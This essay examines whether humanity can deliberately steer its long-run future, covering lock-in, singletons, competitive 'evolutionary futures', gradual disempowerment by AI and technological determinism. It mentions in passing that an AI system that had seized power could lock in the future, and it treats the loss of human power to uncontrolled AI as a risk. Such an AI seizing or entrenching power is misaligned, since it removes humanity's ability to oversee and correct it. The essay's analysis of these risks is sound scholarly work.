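# Can humanity choose its long-run future? Foresight, path dependence and collective choice

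## What it would take for humanity to steer its future

To choose its long-run future, humanity would have to foresee several courses that civilisation could take over centuries or longer, and bring about one of them on purpose. Such a course, or long-run trajectory, includes only the broad features of civilisation: who holds power, what they value and how beings live. Philosophers, biologists, historians and AI researchers have written about whether humanity can make this choice, and they disagree fundamentally. Some hold that competition between states, firms and other groups determines the course whatever anyone wants. Others expect different choices to lead to the same outcome, or think that nobody can see far enough ahead to choose. Others believe that choices with permanent effects will soon be possible. Some would have humanity settle on a good process and leave the outcome open, and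 others deny that humanity is the kind of thing that can choose at all.

### Affecting, choosing and steering

Affecting the future only means making it different from what it would otherwise have been. Every generation does this, and it takes no foresight. The first farmers changed the lives of nearly everyone born since, though they can hardly have foreseen cities or empires.

To choose among foreseen alternatives, someone must also have at least two possible courses in mind, have some idea which actions lead to which, and settle on one. The choice may still fail. The statesmen who founded the League of Nations after the First World War wanted an international body to keep the peace, but a second world war began within twenty years. People steer the future when they act to bring about the course they prefer among those they foresee, and it comes about because they acted.

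People commonly steer outcomes at small and medium scales. The doctors and officials who eradicated smallpox could picture the world with and without the disease, preferred the world without it, and brought it about. *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024), an essay on the forces that have shaped history, gives this as an example of what people can do with a definite goal. It contrasts this with the people of the 1870s, who presumably did not hope that their great-great-grandchildren would have nuclear weapons and a changing climate. They affected the present a great deal but did not steer towards it.

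### Path dependence, contingency, lock-in and singletons

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. English-language keyboards, for instance, have the QWERTY layout because early typewriters had it and typists had learned it. Contingency is how much an outcome would have differed had earlier events or decisions differed. If Europe's borders and legal codes would have been much the same without Napoleon, they were not very contingent on his birth. High contingency only partly helps people who hope to steer the future, because accidents as well as decisions can then change the outcome.

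*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) studies how long institutions could last once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human work at least as well and as cheaply as people. It defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some feature of the world. Human extinction is the plainest case. "Likely" here refers to the probabilities an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. If it referred to our own probabilities, a discovery about the future would count as lock-in even though nothing in the world had changed. Lock-in can also happen without anyone intending it. In another of the paper's examples, many independent groups send colonists into space in different directions, after which nobody can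 ever coordinate them all again.

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would be an example, provided that no independent space colony or alien civilisation lay within reach. A singleton need not be a government. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, Bostrom would count them together as one agency, even if nobody had set it up.

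### An old ambition

People have hoped to steer humanity's long-run future for at least a century. *The Discovery of the Future* (1913), the text of a lecture the novelist H. G. Wells gave in London in 1902, argued that a science of the future was possible. Geologists had used stones to reconstruct a past that no human had witnessed, and Wells thought investigators could similarly infer the future from causes at work in the present. He answered the objection that people are unpredictable by comparing them to grains in a cartload of sand. When the sand is tipped out, anybody can predict the rough shape of the heap without knowing where a particular grain will land.

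Wells saw a difficulty with his own comparison of people to grains of sand, because people can persuade each other and someone like Napoleon does seem to move everyone else. He conceded that if exceptional people matter that much, we can only make conditional prophecies about what will follow if people act in a certain way. But he thought they mattered less, and that history would have gone much the same if Caesar and Napoleon had been swapped at birth with other infants.

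Wells did not remark that the less individuals and their decisions matter, the easier the future is to predict but the less there is to choose. Steering the future requires conditional prophecy, which he treated as a poor second best.

In *Transhumanism*, a 1957 essay later reprinted in a journal, the biologist Julian Huxley (2015) wrote more about responsibility than prediction. He compared humanity to a "managing director" of evolution who had not asked for the job and could not refuse it. People determine the direction of evolution on Earth, he wrote, whether or not they know it. In the terms above, humanity cannot avoid affecting the future, and Huxley wanted people to begin steering it. As a first step he proposed a broad study of human capabilities, but he said little about how a species could come to agree on a goal. His own goals included "quality of people, not mere quantity", and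 Wells too had looked forward to improving the "blood" of the race. Both statements belong to the history of eugenics, and they are a reminder that plans for humanity's future have usually come from particular individuals.

John Stewart's *The Evolutionary Manifesto* (2008) announced a new phase in which humanity would drive evolution intentionally. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* (Stewart, 2019) gives the argument in detail. Stewart observes that living things have repeatedly joined into larger cooperative units: molecular processes into cells, cells into animals, and later bands into tribes and kingdoms into nation states. He argues that free riders, who take the benefits of cooperation and contribute nothing, would wreck such units unless some part of the unit had the power to reward cooperators and suppress free riders. He calls this management, and his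 examples range from RNA in early cells to governments.

The philosopher Karl Popper had objected that a historical trend alone does not justify a prediction, and Stewart accepts that anyone who extends a trend must identify its causes and show that the claim is testable. He adds that selection will not carry the process any further unaided, so people must model their possible futures and take the next step deliberately. A planet-wide organisation would have no rival on Earth to outcompete, so it is hard to see how selection through competition could produce one. But Stewart leaves humanity only the choice of whether to follow a trajectory whose destination is already set.

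### Four requirements

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D bring together four conditions that these writers discuss separately. They expect effective steering when an agent or coalition is powerful enough, farsighted, concerned about long-term consequences and able to coordinate.

To steer the future, people must first know something about where different actions lead in the long run, including which new social forces those actions may set off. A confident forecast of a single future is no help without an account of what would change that future.

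They must also have preferences about those consequences, strong enough to weigh against nearer aims. Most decisions concern the next few years, so the long-run course emerges from systems that people built for short-term purposes. The essay gives the example of factory farming. Many shoppers wanted meat, and markets combined their demand into a system that many people find repugnant and few would have chosen as a whole.

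People can understand a danger and want to avoid it, yet still fail to because they cannot coordinate. In an arms race, each side may prefer that neither arms, but both arm because neither can rely on the other to hold back. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off when all of them do it.

Whoever steers the future also needs the power to make the result last. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D treat power as a background condition, but it should count as a separate requirement, since a coalition could foresee, care and coordinate and still lose to an outsider or to its own successors. On their account, the coalition would have to keep new outside forces from displacing it, and understand and control whatever emerged from within. Laws and constitutions show how hard the second task is, because people chose them but they now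 operate in circumstances their framers never imagined.

None of the four makes up for the lack of another. A singleton, for instance, would have coordination and power by definition, but it would not steer humanity's future if it had poor foresight or no interest in the long run.

All four come in degrees, and humanity has some of each. The essay lists past attempts at large-scale steering, including the framing of the US constitution, the abolition of slavery, communism, the United Nations and the campaigns against climate change. Some succeeded to a significant extent. According to the essay, though, neither the number nor the skill of their supporters explains the results well, and every attempt had important consequences that nobody expected. This assessment is based on a short list of famous cases, without a count of successes and failures, so it can support a conclusion of "some ability,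 far from full control" but not a much more exact one.

### The Choice Transition

The essay places deliberate steering at the end of a long sequence of forces. We would explain the events of ten billion years ago with physics, such as galaxies forming and supernovas producing heavy elements. We would explain those of ten million years ago with biological evolution, and those of ten thousand years ago with culture and the spread of ideas. Each force gave rise to the next. None of them stopped, but the later ones came to explain more of what happened.

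The essay calls the earlier forces blind, meaning that they operated without foresight of the next one. Much of culture has been blind in the same way. People made cheese for thousands of years before anyone knew about bacteria, and kept up farming practices that worked without knowing why. Deliberate steering would differ because agents who could see a new force coming could decide whether to let it grow. Once they had enough influence, they might therefore keep that influence indefinitely. The Choice Transition is the shift to a state in which deliberate choice governs which major forces arise and how they balance.

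This picture of history is suggestive rather than firm. How much physics explains and how much culture explains depends on what one wants explained, and the stated focus here is the growth of complexity in particular. The sequence organises the past but does not measure a trend, and a few earlier successions are weak grounds for expecting another.

Humanity could steer its future without controlling everything. The authors think that, in principle, even a pre-industrial society with a robust enough ideology might have done so, although it could not control storms or harvests. New forces could still appear, as long as people understood and accepted them before they grew large. Many parties with different aims could complete the transition together if they were good enough at foreseeing trouble and agreeing to avoid it. A liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate would qualify.

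An immortal dictator, or an AI system that had seized power, could also complete a Choice Transition, so the transition is not the same as humanity choosing its future and could end any chance of that. The essay cites C. S. Lewis, who warned in *The Abolition of Man* that an age with full power over its descendants would leave them weaker. The essay's guess is that somebody will very probably complete the transition at some point. It allows that the world may always be too complex to foresee, that societies may avoid the transition on purpose (which would itself take some steering), and that AI could either help people to steer or strengthen the forces that leave no room for steering.

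### Five possible futures

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin from the time available. Life on Earth could last for millions of years, and life in space perhaps for trillions. They list five claims about what might happen to intelligent life in that time:

- Extinction: humanity almost certainly dies out within the next million years.
- Darwinian expansion: life spreads through the stars and evolves rapidly towards whatever reproduces best.
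- Moral convergence: reflection reliably leads intelligent beings to one particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- Permanent unpredictability: at no time will anyone be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.
- Early events that become fixed: people can make many features of society last for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes, and what happens early on decides which.

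The first three claims imply that the broad outline of the future is already settled, and the fourth implies that it never will be. The paper defends the fifth claim, that the outline is still open but could be settled fairly soon on a scale of trillions of years.

Most of the rival views about choosing the future correspond to an item on this list. Darwinian expansion is the extreme form of the view that competition determines the future. Moral convergence is one form of the view that different choices lead to the same outcome. Permanent unpredictability goes with the view that nobody can foresee the long run, although that view can be true without it, since the future may be settled even if we can't foresee it. The fifth claim is the view that lasting choices will soon be possible. Extinction doesn't correspond to any of the rival views. Most of their proponents hope to avoid it, and Wells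 ruled it out by what he admitted was an act of faith.

The two remaining views are not on the list because they are answers to other questions. The view that humanity should choose a process and leave the outcome open is advice about what to do if the fifth claim is true. The view that humanity cannot choose is about who, if anyone, decides, and it could be right whichever of the five futures arrives.

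The fifth claim is also weaker than it first looks. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that AGI would make many kinds of very stable institutions feasible, not that anyone will build them. Nor does it claim that the future is highly contingent today, because most people might refuse to create such an institution, or might come to similar values after enough thought. It also suggests that values could settle by default, with little deliberate effort. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D disagree, holding that a lock-in of values more or less requires a Choice Transition. If values can settle by default, the most lasting fact about the future could come about without anyone steering towards it. And even if many stable futures are feasible, the Darwinian one may still come about if the actors who could have chosen otherwise are too busy competing with each other.

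## The view that competition, not choice, sets the course

People who think that competition determines humanity's long-run future often start from the shift to farming, because it was one of the largest changes in human history and seems to have made many of those who lived through it worse off. Ten or twelve thousand years ago nearly everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Nearly everyone now lives on farmed food, though as far as anyone can tell, nobody decided that this should happen.

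### The spread of farming

Farming produces more food from a piece of land than foraging does, so farming communities could grow larger. When farmers and foragers fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years almost the whole world farmed. Yet, as Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and had more disease. They could still win because the fighting depended largely on numbers.

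Jared Diamond, who popularised this account, called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi thinks "mistake" is the wrong word because nobody chose farming. A band that foresaw the result could have refused to plant crops, but its farming neighbours would eventually have become numerous enough to push it off its land. To avoid this, bands everywhere would have had to refuse together, and Stone Age people had no way to arrange that.

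Assadi calls this kind of outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and the term does not cover every kind of competition. A market that a society sets up on purpose can be part of a chosen future, and so can a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied.

The evidence about farming leaves room for doubt. Genetic studies of European populations are consistent with farmers multiplying and spreading, but they cannot show what people wanted. In a 2023 interview on Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi admits that no memoirs survive in which people explain that they would rather not have become farmers. He claims only that the account is plausible, which he thinks is enough to make the worry about the future worth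 considering.

In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's paper, lists other developments of the last ten thousand years that nobody decided on, including complex states, widespread slavery, epidemic disease and stricter social hierarchies. He thinks nobody meaningfully chose the modern world either. He concludes that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or societies drift a good deal at random, though he allows that particular groups, such as the early Christians, have sometimes had a fairly lasting influence.

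A reader objected that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, which looks like a large effect of culture. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can be important and can last, but he thinks technology and economics matter more over long periods. He guesses, from intuition rather than measurement, that the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC if technology and economic life had not changed.

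### Bostrom on unguided evolution

Farmers still had human pleasures and human minds, but Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that further competition could eliminate even these. Evolution has produced consciousness and reason, but this is weak evidence that it will keep producing good things, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligent life had arisen, however rare such planets are. Even if past progress was inevitable, the trend could change direction.

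He describes two ways this could happen, both starting with uploads, which are detailed copies of human brains running on computers. In the first, uploads buy specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for deciding what to do with their lives. Some prefer to do these things themselves, as people today grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and slowly lose out. The result could be a rich and intricate society with no conscious beings to enjoy it. In the second, the workers stay conscious, but those who do nothing except repetitive work displace the rest. Humour, love, sport and art disappear because they no longer help anyone to compete.

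These scenarios sound remote partly because people today are under little pressure to reproduce. Bostrom notes that men who wanted above all to have as many descendants as possible would donate as much sperm as they could to sperm banks. Most men do not, because human desires evolved under other conditions. Human biology also limits how fast families can grow, whereas uploads could copy themselves in moments and their population might double in days. No economy could keep up with that, because even if civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, while unchecked copying grows exponentially. Average income would fall until further copying became unaffordable.

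Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as displays of fitness the way the peacock's tail has. An extravagant display is hard to fake, so it shows that its owner is fit. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Uploads could also hire auditors to verify their abilities, which would take fewer resources than display. And some displays have little value in themselves. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth.

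Bostrom argues against relying mainly on stopping ruthlessly efficient agents from ever arising to prevent such an outcome, because some people alive now would gladly give up leisure and copy themselves if they could, and because only a society that never changed could rule out new variants. He prefers to change which agents succeed, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that keep their richer interests. But a single country with such a policy would fall behind countries without one, and selection would resume among countries, so he concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

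Each step of this argument is conditional. Bostrom says we do not know whether either scenario is the default. He also warns that a singleton might reduce these risks but make it more likely that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent.

Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, coined the term value erosion for the permanent loss, through competition, of much of what is valuable. Assadi thinks an evolutionary future could well amount to this, because success in competition differs from moral worth and it would be strange if the two matched perfectly. If the best possible futures are also many times better than the merely good ones, a future that nobody selected for its goodness will probably fall far short of the best. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He adds that any reason to think decisions have little effect on history is also a reason to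 doubt that a decision to stop value erosion would work.

### Three ways to stop competition

Where Bostrom sees a single remedy, Assadi allows three, and he considers them in order.

A world government could forbid practices that give their users an advantage but lead to a future nobody wants. States might form such a government voluntarily by handing over power, or one country might conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of the world's output to about 15 percent. A similar jump by the United States or China, each of which has roughly 15 percent now, might take that country to 95 percent. Wealth alone might not be enough. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul make it very dangerous to attack. Political units have grown over the millennia, as Stewart also stressed,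 but no state has ever ruled the world. A world government would also have to last, since one that broke up after a million years would have covered only a small part of the time left to life on Earth.

Failing that, states or other actors might coordinate strongly enough to restrain each other. Groups of people sometimes manage a shared resource without any ruler, and states have agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To explain why this does not happen more often, Assadi turns to the political scientist James Fearon's work on war. Fighting destroys lives and property, so there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to it. If two states agreed that one of them had a 60 percent chance of winning, they could divide what they were fighting over in roughly that proportion and skip the war. Fearon identifies two obstacles that can prevent even rational leaders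 from doing so:

- Private information: each side knows more than its rival about its own strength and determination, and often cannot prove what it knows without weakening itself. The United States might like to show that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, but letting inspectors see where they are could make them easier to destroy.
- Inability to commit: the favoured state will be stronger once it holds 60 percent of the territory, and it may then demand more. Businesses solve this problem with contracts that courts enforce, but no court can force a sovereign state to keep its word.

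A pact to hold back from some competitive practice would face two problems. If countries agreed to limit how many digital minds they ran, for example, each would want to know how many the others were hiding and would worry about what the others might do once it had complied.

Technology could weaken these obstacles. Cryptography might let a state prove one fact about its weapons while concealing the rest, and reliable lie detectors might let leaders show that they mean what they say. Countries could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. Assadi is wary of relying on any of this. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for nuclear disarmament inspections that would look honest to expert readers but accept fake warheads as real. The winner did this by changing how many bytes of data the program analysed.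 A treaty-enforcing machine could contain a similar trick.

The last possibility is that defence becomes so much easier than attack that people can ignore their competitors. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman islanders in the Indian Ocean. While farmers were displacing foragers on the continents, the sea protected some islanders because nobody could yet sail to them, and a few still live much as their ancestors did. The islanders did nothing to create this protection, and it weakened when other people built better ships. Some writers hope that distances in space will one day give more lasting protection.

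Assadi disagrees with Bostrom less than it seems. Bostrom would count a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so the first two of Assadi's conditions largely fit within Bostrom's single condition. Assadi's main addition is defence, because Bostrom assumes that a local power which puts other goals ahead of its productivity will eventually lose to rivals, and that does not follow if the rivals can never reach it.

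### A lower bound, and the premise behind it

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, then it must be at least as likely as their joint absence:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers of his own. With invented inputs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the product is 0.336, so anyone who held those beliefs would have to put the chance of an evolutionary future at about 0.34 or higher. This is a minimum because a world government might leave competition alone. Using 0.2 for all three inputs would bring the bound below 1 percent, but that means being 80 percent sure of a world government, 80 percent sure of coordination if there is none, and 80 percent sure of a defensive advantage if both are missing. Assadi's main point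 is that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility. The calculation also assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses power to uncontrolled AI first. If the chance of either happening is, say, 10 percent, the bound falls from 0.34 to about 0.30.

The argument depends on the premise that at least one of the conditions is necessary. Assadi defends this premise, in both the interview and the paper, by saying that he cannot see how else people could avoid an evolutionary future. This is a fair challenge to critics but not a proof, and they could object on several points.

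One of them is his definition of an evolutionary future as one that goes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Competition might, by luck, produce something that people would have welcomed. When this comes up in the interview, Assadi says that he cares more about whether choice was possible than about whether people would have liked the result. That reading makes the premise much easier to defend but also less alarming, since a future that nobody could choose may still be a good one.

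Another challenge comes from an argument by Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, discussed in Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), that altruists need not lose to selfish rivals. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If both are patient, both will gather resources first and use them later, so competition will favour neither. Tomasik finds it plausible that some altruists would survive this way, but he expects them to remain a minority, because corporations, states and people who hope to live for ever can be patient too. Assadi's answer is that the strategy assumes the altruists will eventually be safe enough to use their resources, which amounts to assuming a defensive advantage. The argument therefore does not refute his premise, but it makes the third condition more valuable,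 because people may still hold today's values if safety ever comes.

The more damaging possibility is that, without any of the three conditions, competition would be too weak to push the world in any particular direction, and customs would drift at random. Nobody would have chosen that future either, but competition would not have caused it, so it would not be an evolutionary one. Garfinkel's conclusion covers both drift and competition, while Assadi's formula covers only competition. Someone who is only 70 percent sure that competition would prevail without any of the three conditions should multiply the bound by 0.7, which lowers it from 0.34 to about 0.24.

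Assadi's model deals with coordination and power, two of the four requirements for steering, but not with whether humanity would have enough foresight to choose. The chance that humanity chooses its future is therefore lower than the chance that one of the three conditions holds.

### Why modern societies can afford to be uncompetitive

The modern world is hard to reconcile with this view. It has no world government and only patchy coordination, yet societies maintain many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear energy, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer and would spare them the harm from pollution. Couples have fewer children than they could support. Some constitutions and many features of the world religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive benefit. If competition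 were as strong as the theory requires, it should have eliminated these things.

Assadi accepts the observation but gives two reasons why it may not hold forever. First, people can keep uncompetitive habits because economies have grown faster than populations, raising incomes far above subsistence. But if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth might then push it back down, making the modern era a brief exception. Second, technology has lately been changing too fast for selection to spread the institutions that work best at each level of technology. If technological change eventually slows, selection could catch up.

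The case that growth must end is stronger than the case that poverty must return. A population can stop growing before it reaches subsistence, and many now seem to be heading that way. In the interview, Assadi mentions two ways poverty could still return: digital minds, which are easy to copy, and groups with very high birth rates, which may become a large share of humanity. He calls the first speculative and the second debatable, and recommends a paper that disputes the second. He also criticises writers who have predicted imminent mass starvation. Both possibilities concern the distant future, which leaves a long interval of weak competition when people might put one of the three conditions in place. Assadi has since argued, with the philosopher William MacAskill, that people can substantially influence the long-term future by affecting how values, institutions and power become locked in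 (MacAskill and Assadi 2026, *Beyond existential risk*).

### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that selection is weak at present but thinks this is the danger. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that humanity owes its success to natural selection among cultures, which requires many different cultures, strong pressure on them, and change slow enough for selection to keep up. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease quickly removed those whose customs served them badly. Since then, nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single worldwide elite culture has begun to absorb the nations. Cultures now rarely die, and change is fast, with the world economy doubling in less than twenty years.

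Hanson thinks this problem is confined to norms that an individual cannot easily break alone, such as those about family size, education or status. These now change without any test of whether they help a culture survive, so he expects most of the changes to be harmful. Firms, by contrast, can easily try new products and methods, and innovation there is faster than ever. His leading example of a harmful change is low fertility. If it continues, he projects, world population and the economy will peak and decline, and small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, will take over within a few centuries. A group that doubles every twenty years would be about 33,000 times as large after three centuries. The projection assumes that the children stay in the group and keep having large families even as it grows.

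Hanson blames much of the drift on cultural activists, who were trying to change society on purpose and often succeeded. His own account therefore offers some evidence that people can steer. Hanson would reply that such changes do not last, because cultures that fail to reproduce themselves disappear, along with whatever their members chose. So in his account too, selection eventually determines the outcome, but only after a period of decline.

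The weakest part of Hanson's case is the claim that the world's elites now form a single culture. Assadi, who once found this claim more convincing, points out in the interview that medieval Europe's elite shared Latin, the Church and the great universities, and that many of Europe's ruling families were closely related before the First World War. Elite cultures may merge and separate without any lasting trend. Hanson also blames drift for many problems, from mental illness to excessive regulation, without showing that weaker selection caused them. Low fertility is better evidence because it directly affects whether a culture lasts.

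### Gradual disempowerment

Farming spread because it fed more people, and for a long time afterwards the side with more people had an advantage. Advanced AI could remove that advantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that current trends and incentives alone could cause people to lose their influence over the main systems of society bit by bit, with no sudden takeover and no single breakthrough in AI.

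Employment is the simplest example of how this could happen. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power over both. If AI does a job better or more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that replaces them. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, but firms and governments then depend a little less on people, so they have less reason to serve them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an extreme case in which people have no viable jobs and cannot afford to live. Nobody needs to intend this result, and the AI systems need not be hostile. Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing it would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and much new research, so their remedy depends heavily on the second of Assadi's conditions.

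Garfinkel's argument suggests an objection to the way people describe this danger. Kulveit and colleagues want society's development to remain "meaningfully guided by human values", but if no generation has ever chosen its future, there is less guidance to lose than the phrase implies. Garfinkel prefers to say that individuals might lose influence over their own lives, or that humanity might miss a rare chance to take control. A reader of his post replied that people can lose the potential to control their future without ever having controlled it. That seems right, and it leaves most of the worry in place. The comparison with the present is still fair in one respect, because humans still held power after farming made life worse for many people.

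Who owns the machines would also matter. Tomasik expected today's rich to invest in the companies that build advanced AI and to try to influence its values, so that much of the resulting power would stay with existing elites and their descendants. Most people would then lose influence, though humanity as a whole would not. Governments could tax the owners to support everyone else. This would prevent destitution, but people who depend on a state that no longer needs them could do little to keep the payments coming.

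*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their power. But that loss may itself slow the development of AI, since mass unemployment could provoke a political reaction or leave firms without customers. A slow loss also gives people more time to notice and respond than a sudden one would. However, a country that responded by keeping AI out of its firms and army might fall behind one that did not, and extra time would be of little use if countries could not agree to hold back together.

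## The view that different choices lead to the same outcome

Even people with no rivals to fear might find that their choices made little difference. They could decide when a change came, or by what route, but civilisation would still end up with the same technologies or the same values. On this view, the long-run future has low contingency. Some writers make this claim about technology, which is a form of technological determinism, and others make it about moral beliefs.

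### A fixed order of inventions

Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives us a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, split this idea into the claims that inventions come in a fixed order and that each stage of technology brings a particular kind of society.

Heilbroner defended the first claim for any society that tries to improve its methods of production. Inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Technology also seldom leaps ahead. For example, nobody in 1700 tried to extract power from the atom. Heilbroner also thought many scientists could predict in general terms what technology would be able to do in 25 or even 50 years, which would be odd if inventions arrived at random.

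He explained the order by what people know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in the ancient world, but a useful steam engine needed large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit. Other industries also had to be able to supply the parts and adapt their own products, which took specialised firms and slowly accumulated capital.

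Heilbroner claimed only that a single fixed order of invention was plausible, and his evidence does not establish one. An invention must come after whatever it depends on, but two inventions that do not depend on each other can come in either order. As Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism*, nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Ten inventions that all depend on the same earlier one, but not on each other, could follow it in 3,628,800 different orders.

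Heilbroner was more cautious about the second claim. A steam-powered factory needs workers who keep fixed hours at one site and managers to coordinate them, whoever owns it. But the Soviet Union called itself socialist while using much the same machinery as the older capitalist countries, so he thought Marx should have written "industrial manager" rather than "industrial capitalist". He expected the computer age to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but declined to predict whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge. So even if he was right about the order of inventions, that order would not determine who holds power.

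### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a version of this view that does not require technologies to arrive in a fixed order. According to his technological completion conjecture, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

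A capability here is something people can do, such as flying, rather than a particular device. One writer whom Heilbroner cites counted 21 basically different means of flying, any of which would provide that capability. Research priorities can speed up or delay a capability. If people neglect it, they may still reach it by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort.

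Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. A permanent worldwide ban would have this effect, but advances in other fields would probably make the banned technology easier to develop and the ban harder to enforce.

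The conjecture applies only if research continues, so it implies nothing about which capabilities people would obtain before dying out or giving up research for good. Whether research continues is partly up to people, so this version of the view still leaves them at least one very large choice.

*Technological inevitability* (2008), a blog post, argues that the hope of profit alone does not make a technology inevitable. Its examples of technologies that never fully developed are the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder. Drago adds that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts. These examples count against the idea that a useful technology spreads as soon as it can, but not against Bostrom's conjecture. Later societies used water mills and carts widely, and people who did not buy a Betamax could record television on a rival machine. The conjecture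 has no deadline, so it would still be true if a capability took a million years to arrive. That makes it hard to refute, but also of limited use to anyone making plans.

Bostrom himself draws only modest conclusions from it. People may obtain a capability and never use it, and what they do with it may depend on laws, customs, individual decisions and luck.

### Mechanize and the case for inevitable automation

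The company Mechanize defends a much stronger claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, including AI agents that can replace human workers entirely, in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now. Mechanize's business is automation, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there, so the company has an interest in the conclusion. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not make the argument wrong.

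Barnett and colleagues admit that people have held some technologies back. They think restricting nuclear power was easy because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at nearly the same cost. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning looks like a real exception, but it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that humanity cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

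They argue that full automation is such a technology. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The same reasoning applies to almost every job, so a country that refused to adopt advanced AI would quickly fall behind other countries.

Drago objects that nobody could show this view to be false, because whenever people do without a technology, the view's defenders can say that its advantage was not decisive after all. The objection is fair if defenders judge which advantages are decisive only after the event. Barnett and colleagues partly avoid it by naming full automation in advance, but they set no date by which it must happen.

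Drago's example of renewable energy is more damaging to this view. For a long time there was no good substitute for fossil fuels. Governments and investors then paid for wind and solar power before either could compete, and both became much cheaper. If people can create substitutes, whether a technology is irreplaceable depends partly on what they chose to develop earlier. Drago hopes that AI tools which assist workers could compete with AI that replaces them. He concedes that this would have to happen soon, because people who have lost their jobs can no longer pay for such tools.

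The Mechanize argument also depends on rivalry. A country falls behind only if others keep automating, so a world government or a strong treaty would remove much of the pressure. Jan Kulveit, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly objects that the argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together, and that a more intentional civilisation could choose which technologies to pursue. This is possible, but he would still have to show how humanity could develop this ability before full automation arrives.

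### When determinism could be true

Allan Dafoe complains that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss views they dislike. He uses it for a range of claims about how far technology develops by its own logic and how far it shapes society. In the strongest versions, human choices affect neither how technology develops nor how it shapes society. In weaker ones, technology makes some social arrangements easier or cheaper, and people can refuse them if they accept the disadvantages. Barnett and colleagues hold a view close to the strongest versions. Heilbroner made a strong claim about the order of inventions but a weaker one about society, which he called "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James.

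Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they look at. The historian Thomas Misa noticed that scholars who take a broad view of history tend to treat machines as a cause of change, while those who study particular cases closely do not. Local choices may cancel out over centuries, or scholars who take the broad view may miss them.

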